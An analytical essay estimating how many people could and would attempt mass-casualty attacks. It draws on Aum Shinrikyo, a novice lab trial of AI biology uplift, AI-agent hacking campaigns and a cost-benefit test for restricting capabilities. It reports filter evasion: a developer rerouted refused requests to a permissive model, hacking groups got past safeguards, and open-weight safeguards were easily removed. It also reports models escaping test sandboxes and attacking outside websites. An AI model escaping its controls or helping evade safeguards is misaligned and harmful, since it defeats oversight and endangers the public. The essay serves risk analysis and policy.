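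*P* also depends on how much effort an attack takes. Someone in a brief crisis could carry out an attack that takes an afternoon, but one that takes a year excludes everyone who loses the desire to attack within months. A rate observed for one weapon may therefore be badly wrong for another.

*P* also includes more than the residual. Sotos includes accidents, and lists folly, ineptitude and poor design alongside hatred and mental illness. Shovelain and Turchin think the most dangerous case is "rational risk-taking", where people go ahead because they underestimate the harm. The historical evidence below covers deliberate attacks, so it leaves out this part of *P*.

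### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group discovered so far, according to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The sect began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

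Much of what is known about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project behind it. The team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row.

The sect seriously tried to use two biological agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax. It made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain the toxin. Mice showed no effects from it, and a member who reportedly slipped into a tank nearly drowned but didn't fall ill. Members sprayed the liquid near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Imperial Palace, but apparently nobody was harmed or even noticed the attacks. The anthrax attacks harmed no people either. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the sect never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, and that even with one it would probably have failed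 at a later stage.

Lack of money did not hold back the sect's biological programme. Its head had done doctoral studies in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the think tank CNAS, records Danzig saying at the report's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect did make sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

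*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the sect's engineering failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Members looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. The beliefs that made the sect want an apocalypse probably also made it worse at producing one. This is somewhat reassuring, but one unusual group isn't enough to establish a general pattern.

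About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, including murders and the releases of chemical and biological agents. Many ordinary members helped, often unknowingly. In estimating *P*, Aum is therefore better counted as one actor than as 10,000. It kept trying after repeated failures, so if it had become capable, its own yearly rate would have been close to one.

### Letters, airliners and the terrorism record

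Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt of this kind, the anthrax letters mailed to news organizations and the US Congress in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher who had killed himself before he could be tried. Ivins had the training and access that Aum lacked. But some of the letters included advice to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

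A rate can be estimated only very roughly from one case. If 10,000 people worldwide had comparable skills and access over 30 years, one attack in that time would suggest a rate of about one per 300,000 person-years. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one per 12 million to one per 54,000, and the figure of 10,000 people is itself a guess.

Airline pilots are a better test in one respect, because every one of them can kill a hundred or more people on any working day. Official investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in 2013, killing 33 people, and a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing 150. Other cases are disputed or unexplained. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed in 1999, American investigators blamed the relief first officer's control inputs, while Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical fault. If every serious suspicion is correct,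 there were perhaps six deliberate crashes between 1995 and 2025. If there were 200,000 airline pilots on average, they worked six million pilot-years over that period, so two to six crashes give a rate between one in three million and one in a million per pilot per year.

Pilots pass medical checks and have long careers to protect, which probably lowers the rate of deliberate crashes. Even so, that rate may overestimate how many people would use other weapons. A pilot can crash an aircraft within minutes, and some who did so may have wanted mainly to die. Few of them would have spent a year building a weapon.

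The general record of terrorism covers far more attackers, but fewer who were capable of mass destruction. The Global Terrorism Database, kept at the University of Maryland, lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. None killed 10,000 people, and the deadliest, those of 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 in total. If attacks that killed 10,000 people happened once every 17 years on average, the chance of seeing none in half a century would be only about 5 per cent.

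*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that senior public figures and political scientists had predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years after Aum was active, no attack on the scale they feared had occurred. This doesn't show that *P* is low. There may have been few attacks because few people were willing, or because almost nobody was able. A tool that makes people able would add few attacks in the first case but could add many in the second.

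A group known to be capable would help to separate them. Suppose Righetti's baseline of about 89,000 capable people had held constant for ten years and none of them had made an attempt. The 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly rate would be about one attempt per 300,000 capable people. Almost all estimates are lower than that, so even ten years without an attempt would rule out very few of them.

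### What attackers want

Most political violence is meant for an audience. In the 1970s the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins observed that terrorists wanted many people watching more than they wanted many people dead. A group that needs recruits, money or concessions can lose all of them by killing too many people, and a contagious disease would also infect its own supporters. Jenkins later revised his view, because some groups had come to want both.

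The available data fit the idea that most attackers have a recognizable cause. *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2020) examines 152 people who acted alone after the September 11 attacks. Of these, 58 were right-wing, 40 were jihadist and 36 acted over a single issue, together 88 per cent of the total. Someone fighting over a single issue usually wants to change a society, which requires that the society survive. But a cause doesn't guarantee restraint, since 70 per cent of the jihadists chose civilian targets.

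People who want to kill everyone are a different group, and researchers have paid them little attention, as Émile P. Torres complained in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016). Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016) argued that a dangerous tool causes a catastrophe only when an agent uses it through "error or terror", and that earlier work had studied the tools and neglected the agents. Torres's examples of such agents include religious terrorists who expect an apocalypse, ecoterrorists, and lone killers with private motives. These categories are useful for deciding where to look, but not for estimating how many people are in each.

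*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds motives from an imagined future in which more people wish for human extinction. Some want to punish humanity for past genocides or environmental harm. Others want to end suffering, make room for AI, or exercise the greatest possible power over other people. The paper also mentions a real group, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, which asks people to stop having children. Its members are no more likely than anyone else to commit mass murder, so counting everyone who would prefer a world without humans would greatly overstate how many people would use such a capability.

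Torres later reassessed the approach in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), comparing it with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. This may well be a government or a company that never wanted a catastrophe. Torres thinks researchers need both approaches.

*P* therefore depends on the size of the harm. Some people who would kill a thousand members of an enemy group would not kill a million strangers, and even fewer people would kill everybody, including themselves. A rate based on ordinary terrorism is probably too high for a weapon that would also kill people on the attacker's own side.

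### Ability and malice

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suspects that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm are negatively correlated, because long training selects for patient people with careers to lose. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with no wish to kill strangers, while a disturbed loner may want to but can't. Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation by guiding the loner through the work.

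Able people may be less inclined to attack even though many terrorists are fairly well educated. As Amodei points out, if an attack takes high ability, those who succeed will have high ability either way. An invented example shows this, and also shows how much the number of attackers depends on the correlation between ability and the inclination to attack. Suppose a country has 100 million people, of whom a million are skilled enough to carry out an attack, and a new tool makes everyone else equally able.

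| Yearly willingness to attack | Attackers a year before the tool | Attackers a year after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled: 1 in 10 million; others: 1 in a million | 0.1 | 99 | About 990 times |
| Everyone: 1 in a million | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Skilled: 1 in a million; others: 1 in 10 million | 1 | 11 | 11 times |

In all three rows, every attacker is skilled before the tool arrives, so we can't tell from the education of past attackers which row is correct. If Amodei is right, the danger grows much faster than the number of capable people. Righetti's assumed rates, which are highest for biologists, are closer to the last row. The two positions are partly compatible, because biologists might be unusually peaceful and still make up most of the people who would think of using a virus. Once a tool can coach anyone, however, familiarity with biology matters less relative to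 general willingness to kill.

Amodei supports his view with rare exceptions: Ivins, Aum Shinrikyo and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs. These cases show that able people sometimes attack, but nobody has compared how often they do so with how often similar people without the training do. Amodei also says that none of the three used a contagious agent because they were unable to make one. This is plausible for Aum, which tried to produce Ebola, but less so for Kaczynski and Ivins, who may never have wanted to start an epidemic.

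Aum also shows that an organization can get around the correlation by combining one person's malice with another's training. Asahara, the sect's leader, supplied the malice. He had worked as an acupuncturist, and the training came from the sect's virologist, Seiichi Endo, whom Amodei mistakenly calls its leader. An organization can also send a willing member to learn the skill. Sotos considers the extreme case, in which someone acquires a civilization-ending skill in order to use it, so that *P* for that person is 1. Long training discourages impulsive people, but it wouldn't stop someone like this.

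Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use such a tool may not want to. A biological attack could infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of careful work, which may be too much for most disturbed loners, even with help. He adds that methods seem to go in and out of fashion among killers. Serial murder was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later became more common, though no change in technology explains the shift.

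His answer is that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, ideological terrorists are often patient, and a sufficiently destructive attack has to happen only once. The point about fashion supports his answer as much as the objection, because one famous biological attack could inspire others. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk "across millions of people and a few years of time". Even a very small *P* would make the risk serious. With three million capable people over three years, about one successful attack per 85 million such people a year would give a 10 per cent risk.

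### The range the evidence allows

A reasonable estimate is that between one in 100 million and one in a million of the people who could kill very large numbers of others would attempt it each year. The airline crashes support the upper end, although crashing an aircraft is far quicker than making most weapons. The lower end is Righetti's assumption for people without scientific training, which is based on judgement. The one anthrax case is compatible with most of the upper half of this range and with rates well above it.

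There is no comparable evidence about attempts to kill everyone, because nobody capable of it is known to have tried. Sotos says that a *P* below one in a billion is "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature", but this is a guess, and his *P* includes accidents.

If every attempt succeeded and society accepted a 1 per cent risk over ten years, it could tolerate about 1,000 people having the capability at the top of the range and about 100,000 at the bottom. Both limits would be a hundred times higher if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded.

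## What AI has done to the number of people who are able

A limit of 1,000 or 100,000 capable people is of little use unless we know roughly how many there are now, and AI may be raising that number. An AI model can explain a subject to someone who never studied it, write code for someone who can't program, break a long project into steps, and help find out why a step failed. It can do much of the work itself when the work is entirely on a computer. But it does not by itself supply materials, a laboratory or hands-on skill.

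Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, used "deskilling" to mean a gradual fall in the knowledge people need to use a technology. He was thinking mainly of forged text, voices and faces. Researchers can publish a bare idea, a detailed paper, a trained model or a finished product, and each takes less skill to use than the one before. He expected the number of people able to misuse machine learning to grow constantly.

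How many more people a tool makes able to carry out an attack depends on what else they lack. Suppose that in a population of a million, 10 per cent know the theory behind some attack, 5 per cent have the practical skill and 2 per cent can get the materials. If these traits are unrelated, 100 people have all three, and teaching everyone the theory raises the number to 1,000. But people with the practical skill usually know the theory already. If all of them do, 1,000 people were able from the start, and teaching everyone else the theory adds no one. A tool that also replaced the skill would raise the number to 20,000, limited only by access to the materials.

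### Tacit knowledge

In biology, the argument is largely about tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. If the hard part of making a pathogen is tacit, a chatbot that can explain everything in the textbooks enables few more people to make one. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological programme failed despite the group's money and trained virologist.

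The opposing view is that much of this knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down. A video can show a hand movement, and an AI model can do part of a supervisor's job by examining a photograph of a failed experiment. Machines can take over some of the handwork. Aum's failure is also weak evidence about manual skill, since the sect probably never had a dangerous strain to grow.

Testing novices in a laboratory is a better way to settle this than arguing from one sect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a test between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic,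 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in the general use of AI models. Their five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

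The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Almost everyone had expected more people to succeed and AI to matter more.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
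| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect, or even made success less likely, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

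Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The same analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the whole sequence by only about 1.3, again with an interval that includes no effect. This is well below the near tripling that would result from multiplying together the 1.4 for each of the three core tasks.

There were also smaller signs that AI helped. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Partial progress matters because a would-be attacker who gets further before failing may succeed later.

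The trial partly supports both sides of the tacit-knowledge dispute. More than half of the people with neither a teacher nor AI managed to grow cells, the task thought to need a teacher most. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that watching someone work teaches things that text can't. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, although much of that task is choosing the right fragments and supplies on paper. The models often gave wrong sequences, and the novices could not tell. People also learn by experience which answers to distrust, and that judgment may be harder to replace than manual skill.

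### From the trial to the number of capable people

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, estimates that about 89,000 people are capable now. If mid-2025 models multiplied that whole number by 1.4, it would be about 125,000. At 2.6, the top of the interval, it would be about 230,000. Both results are far below the 981,000 in his scenario where AI can coach beginners. They are also rough inferences, because the trial measured separate tasks and not finished weapons, and his 89,000 includes people with far more training than the participants had.

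The trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by providing the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could spend years and hire help.

The models have also improved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer be sure this is true of its current models. This statement does not measure how much the current models would help such a user.

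*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard biology test questions no longer reveal much about AI models, and that the models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to bear on real risks. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can operate other software, and found that they could begin to use specialized biological design programs. Until now, using these programs has required specialist expertise.

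Neither result gives a direct estimate of how many people are able to cause mass harm. The models in the trial already beat experts on written biology tests, but they made little difference to what novices finished in the laboratory. The design programs could change that, because if an agent can choose the right DNA fragments, it removes the step at which many of the novices failed.

### Scientists and engineers who already had the training

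Evidence about real misuse comes mainly from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic describes five cases in which biologists used its Claude models for work that could support developing weapons. It closed the accounts involved between December 2025 and August 2026.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Anthropic's models from countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Some were planning research at a military institute on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, and the platform's developer then arranged to send refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters had confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judges gave mainly clerical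 help.

Its stronger Opus 5 model drafted a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The filters barely interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to keep known weapons away from novices.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm, and outside researchers can't check its account because it withheld their names, countries and methods. It describes trained scientists, backed by laboratories, who used Claude to save time. If any of them could make a weapon with Claude, they could probably have made it more slowly without it, so the number of people able to make one would be no larger. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, drew a similar lesson in The New York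 Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), where his concern was the state programmes of Russia, China and North Korea.

The company's cases involving conventional weapons follow the same pattern. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to write guidance code for rockets, work for which it would otherwise have had to find software engineers, but it already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

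All of this evidence has a large gap, because providers see only their own customers and publish the cases they consider most notable. Their reports would rarely include novices who tried and failed, or people who used a downloaded model on a private computer.

### Hacking

There is much more evidence about hacking, because attacks happen every day. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a Chinese-linked spying group attacked high-value targets with a DeepSeek model and a second commercial one. The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a model tools for breaking into networks, records what the model finds and divides the work among several agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), one ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries in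 11 days.

CrowdStrike, a security company, confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organizations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, though it had only moderate confidence about some of them. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, said that hackers working by hand usually enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

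A human operator still chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points. Between those points the agents worked alone, and in one intrusion the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The heaviest AI user in the laboratory trial used 1.4 million in eight weeks. A novice at a laboratory bench has to read each answer and carry it out by hand, while an agent on a network can act on its own answer at once.

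The campaign did not increase the number of people able to carry out such attacks, since the group had been breaking into government networks since at least 2021. The number of attacks one group could make did increase, but that is a different term in the formula for expected harm. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) likewise reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI.

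CrowdStrike also counted 89 per cent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026). This count would rise if existing hackers took up AI, even if the total number of hackers and attacks stayed the same. The researchers found that these adversaries mostly used AI to improve methods they already had.

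Other cases suggest that AI is helping newcomers to hack, or at least helping people work above their previous level. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article, describes a Russian-speaking group and an Indonesian-speaking group that showed less technical skill than the other two but still broke into several targets. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker, unconnected profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

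None of these cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with ordinary hacking tools, which were already plentiful. The investigators also studied people they were able to catch, and all four groups in the WIRED article had left their own servers open to view. The number of people who can run a serious intrusion has probably grown, but no one has measured by how much.

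Causing mass harm takes more than breaking into a computer system. These reports describe spying, theft and extortion. In the most alarming case, the criminals said they could control the charging of electric cars in the homes of an energy company's customers. Someone who can read a ministry's email can't necessarily shut down a country's power supply for weeks, so these intrusions are little evidence of how many people could cause such a blackout.

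Many experts are more worried than the recorded cases alone would justify. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts put the chance of AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent, even with practical precautions. The survey's definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. The estimate summarizes expert opinion and can't be used to count the people capable of such attacks.

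### Why software spreads faster

A hacking program contains much of the skill needed to use it, so one expert's work can make thousands of other people more capable as soon as they copy it. In late August 2026, Google's threat researchers began finding the hacking program ARTEX among several groups, including extortion gangs. Its developer withdrew the original code in October because of misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. A written laboratory method can spread just as quickly, but everyone who copies it still has to find the materials and carry out the work.

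Software also lets people practice quickly and cheaply. Google's researchers recorded ARTEX performing 27 actions in 23 seconds. If one approach fails, little is lost and the agents try another. In the laboratory trial, a mistake with living cells could set the work back by days. Someone learning to hack with AI can therefore make more attempts in an afternoon than a novice biologist makes in a year.

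Defenders are often slow, which keeps old methods useful. In the espionage campaign, the agents entered a Greek government network with keys from a 2022 file, because the owner had apparently never changed them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

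People still did some of the important work in these attacks. In a separate campaign against schools and universities, studied by the security company Kaspersky, the attackers broke in by hand. They later installed an AI agent, which helped them take over the main administrator accounts in three to four days. A Google researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human in control. That may reflect the attackers' choices more than the software's limits. During the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that models under test had escaped their controls and attacked outside websites, according to Ding and Anderson at Bloomberg.

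A software fix can spread as easily as an attack. Once a company repairs a flaw, attacks that relied on it stop working, so the number of people capable of a particular cyberattack can fall within days, whereas a person who has learned to grow a virus keeps the skill.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Open-weight models run outside any provider's control. RAND, a policy research institute, tested several of them for biological risk in 2026. Steph Guerra, who led the work, says their abilities were quite comparable to those of the best models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information is one small step towards an attack. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

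Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* gives an older average of roughly three months. These estimates depend on which models and tests the researchers compare, so the newer figures don't prove that the gap is widening.

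The lag's effect on the number of capable people has to be inferred. Suppose a new hosted model could coach beginners as well as the AI in Righetti's scenario does. That would add about 892,000 capable people and 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. Perfect filters would prevent that increase until someone published an equally good open-weight model. They would avoid about 300,000 actor-years and 0.3 percentage points of risk if the lag were four months, or about 520,000 actor-years and 0.5 percentage points if it were seven. After that, the full 0.9 percentage points would apply every year unless something else, such as control of the materials, kept the number of capable people down.

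The filters don't work perfectly, so the real delay is shorter. The four groups in the WIRED article mostly used versions of Claude, a hosted model, and got past its safeguards. But a lag measured on general tests may underestimate the lag for a particular dangerous skill, because a model can match its rivals at programming and still be worse at virology.

The lag also depends on what companies decide to publish. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of theirs before release. By then, China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack vital infrastructure. If other developers also withhold weights or reduce hacking ability, the gap in hacking could grow while the gap in ordinary abilities stays small. But the reductions may not go far enough. Kimi K3, an earlier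 Moonshot model, broke out of its test environment when the UK AI Security Institute tested it, though it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

Copying has the opposite effect. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its answers, without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained on such answers could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject, and the safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its counts come from its own investigation, but distillation would help explain why the lag is only a few months.

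Even the developers of most open-weight AI models may not know how much their models increase the number of people able to cause mass harm. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of these models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It recommends four kinds of evaluation suited to models that anyone can alter. Most of the families had undergone none of the four, and one had undergone all of them.

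## A test for when to restrict a capability

A limit on the number of capable people doesn't settle whether a particular restriction is worthwhile. Nearly everyone a restriction affects is harmless, so a government has to weigh what they lose against the attacks the restriction prevents. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a way to do this. The same reasoning applies to any dual-use technology, and some of the paper's examples come from chemistry and nuclear weapons.

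### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell call the steps from capability to harm the Misuse Chain. First, somebody acquires the capability, which often takes more than an AI model. A person who wants to flood a social network with AI-written propaganda, for example, also needs accounts that look real. The misuse then causes harm, in this case when people read the posts and believe them. Afterwards, society responds by punishing the culprit, compensating victims or changing the rules.

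Each step offers a chance to intervene. The developer could filter the model's output, and the network could ask for identification before opening an account. Once posts are up, the network could label them or slow their spread. The federal government's comment website now tests whether commenters are human, partly because in 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them a program had written them.

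Measures late in the chain are usually better targeted because more facts are available by then. If someone asks a model for the best way to hack a certain network, the developer can't easily tell whether the question comes from a thief or from the network's own security staff, but investigators can tell after a break-in. This is one reason police mostly punish crimes instead of restricting people's ability to commit them. Exceptions include treaty controls on ingredients for chemical weapons and software that stops some commercial drones at the edge of forbidden areas.

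Some measures at the capability stage don't block anyone. A provider can log what its model produces, or add a hidden statistical pattern to the text so that a detector can recognize it later. Legitimate users lose little apart from some privacy, and the police or a social network can act more precisely afterwards. But a log is little use against an attack that kills thousands before anyone reads the log.

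### Harm prevented and benefit lost

To compare restrictions, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

score = (misuses / uses × average harm / average benefit) × (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught × effect on misuses / effect on uses)

The first bracket is the value ratio, which compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The second is the targetedness ratio, where "effect" means how much of the harm or benefit the restriction removes in the cases it catches.

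With its terms rearranged, the score is the harm a restriction prevents divided by the benefit lost. The harm prevented is the number of misuses multiplied by the average harm, the share of misuses caught and the restriction's effect on those. The benefit lost is the product of the matching terms for legitimate uses. When the score is above 1, the harm prevented exceeds the benefit lost.

The paper also defines the targetedness ratio in words, as the percentage fall in the value of uses divided by the percentage fall in harm. This inverts the formula and would give the best-targeted restriction the lowest score. The formula must be the intended definition, since the paper elsewhere treats a high ratio as a point in a restriction's favour.

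Suppose there is one misuse for every 100,000 legitimate uses, and the misuse does 50,000 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. In the table, one unit is the benefit of one legitimate use, and a restriction is assumed to remove all the harm or benefit in every case it catches.

| Restriction | Misuses stopped | Uses stopped | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Score | Net gain |
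| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | 80% | 2% | 40,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 38,000 |
| Stricter filter | 90% | 4% | 45,000 | 4,000 | 11 | 41,000 |
| Very strict filter | 95% | 10% | 47,500 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 37,500 |
| Ban | 60% | 60% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 0.5 | −30,000 |

The ban stops only 60 per cent of harmful use and 60 per cent of honest use, because some people keep old copies or find another supplier. Since it reduces both equally, its targetedness ratio is 1, and it can be worthwhile only if the technology does more harm than good overall. The ban would be even less worthwhile if attackers ignored it more often than honest users did.

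The filter scores 20 even though it blocks 2,500 legitimate uses for each misuse it stops. This is acceptable in the example because each legitimate use is worth so little compared with the harm from a misuse, but the people blocked may disagree.

The policy with the highest score isn't always the best one. The stricter filter scores lower than the ordinary one but has a larger net gain, because the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra benefit it gives up. Moving to the very strict filter would give up more benefit than the further harm it prevented. A government that chose the highest score might settle for a filter that stops only a few obvious misuses. The formula also leaves out the fixed cost of building and running the restriction.

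Anthropic's recent changes are a real example of targeting. It sells the same underlying model as Fable for general use and as Mythos for vetted organizations. When Fable blocks a request about biology or cybersecurity, an older model from the company's Opus line answers instead, so the user keeps some of the benefit. In the worked example, if honest users kept three quarters of the benefit and attackers got nothing useful, the filter's score would rise from 20 to 80. The gain would be smaller if the older model helped attackers too.

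*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because so many were mistakes, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further cut of about 55 per cent in all blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, based on early testing. If a filter like the one in the table made 55 per cent fewer mistakes and still caught 80 per cent of misuses, its score would rise from 20 to about 44. But a filter that misses more misuse also blocks less, and the claim that Fable's safeguards are as robust as before is Anthropic's own.

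Anthropic has published both halves of the ratio for a different system, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system finds 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures look similar to the invented filter's, but the system only flags conversations for review and doesn't block them, and the figures don't count misuse that the expensive classifier misses.

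### Three conditions for restriction

Few of the formula's terms can be measured well, so Anderljung and Hazell also give three conditions that make a capability restriction more likely to be justified:

- measures later in the chain are not effective enough;
- the harm from misuse is large;
- there is a way to restrict the capability with little effect on legitimate use.

Nuclear weapons meet the condition about later measures. Defence against them is difficult, and retaliation could lead to a larger war, so governments try to stop others from getting them. The formula has no separate term for this condition, so "average harm" should mean the harm that would remain after defences and law enforcement. If these could prevent nine tenths of the harm in the worked example, the filter's score would fall from 20 to 2.

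A capability's harms can outweigh its benefits, as with an app designed to make fake nude pictures of real people. Anderljung and Hazell think society would be better off without such a tool, so a blunt restriction would do no significant damage. Harms can also be severe in absolute terms but smaller than the benefits. A ban would then be a mistake, but it makes sense to devote substantial resources to developing a well-targeted restriction.

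Their toxin case belongs to the second kind. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoids poisonous molecules and made it search for them. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, and it predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the model from public data and software.

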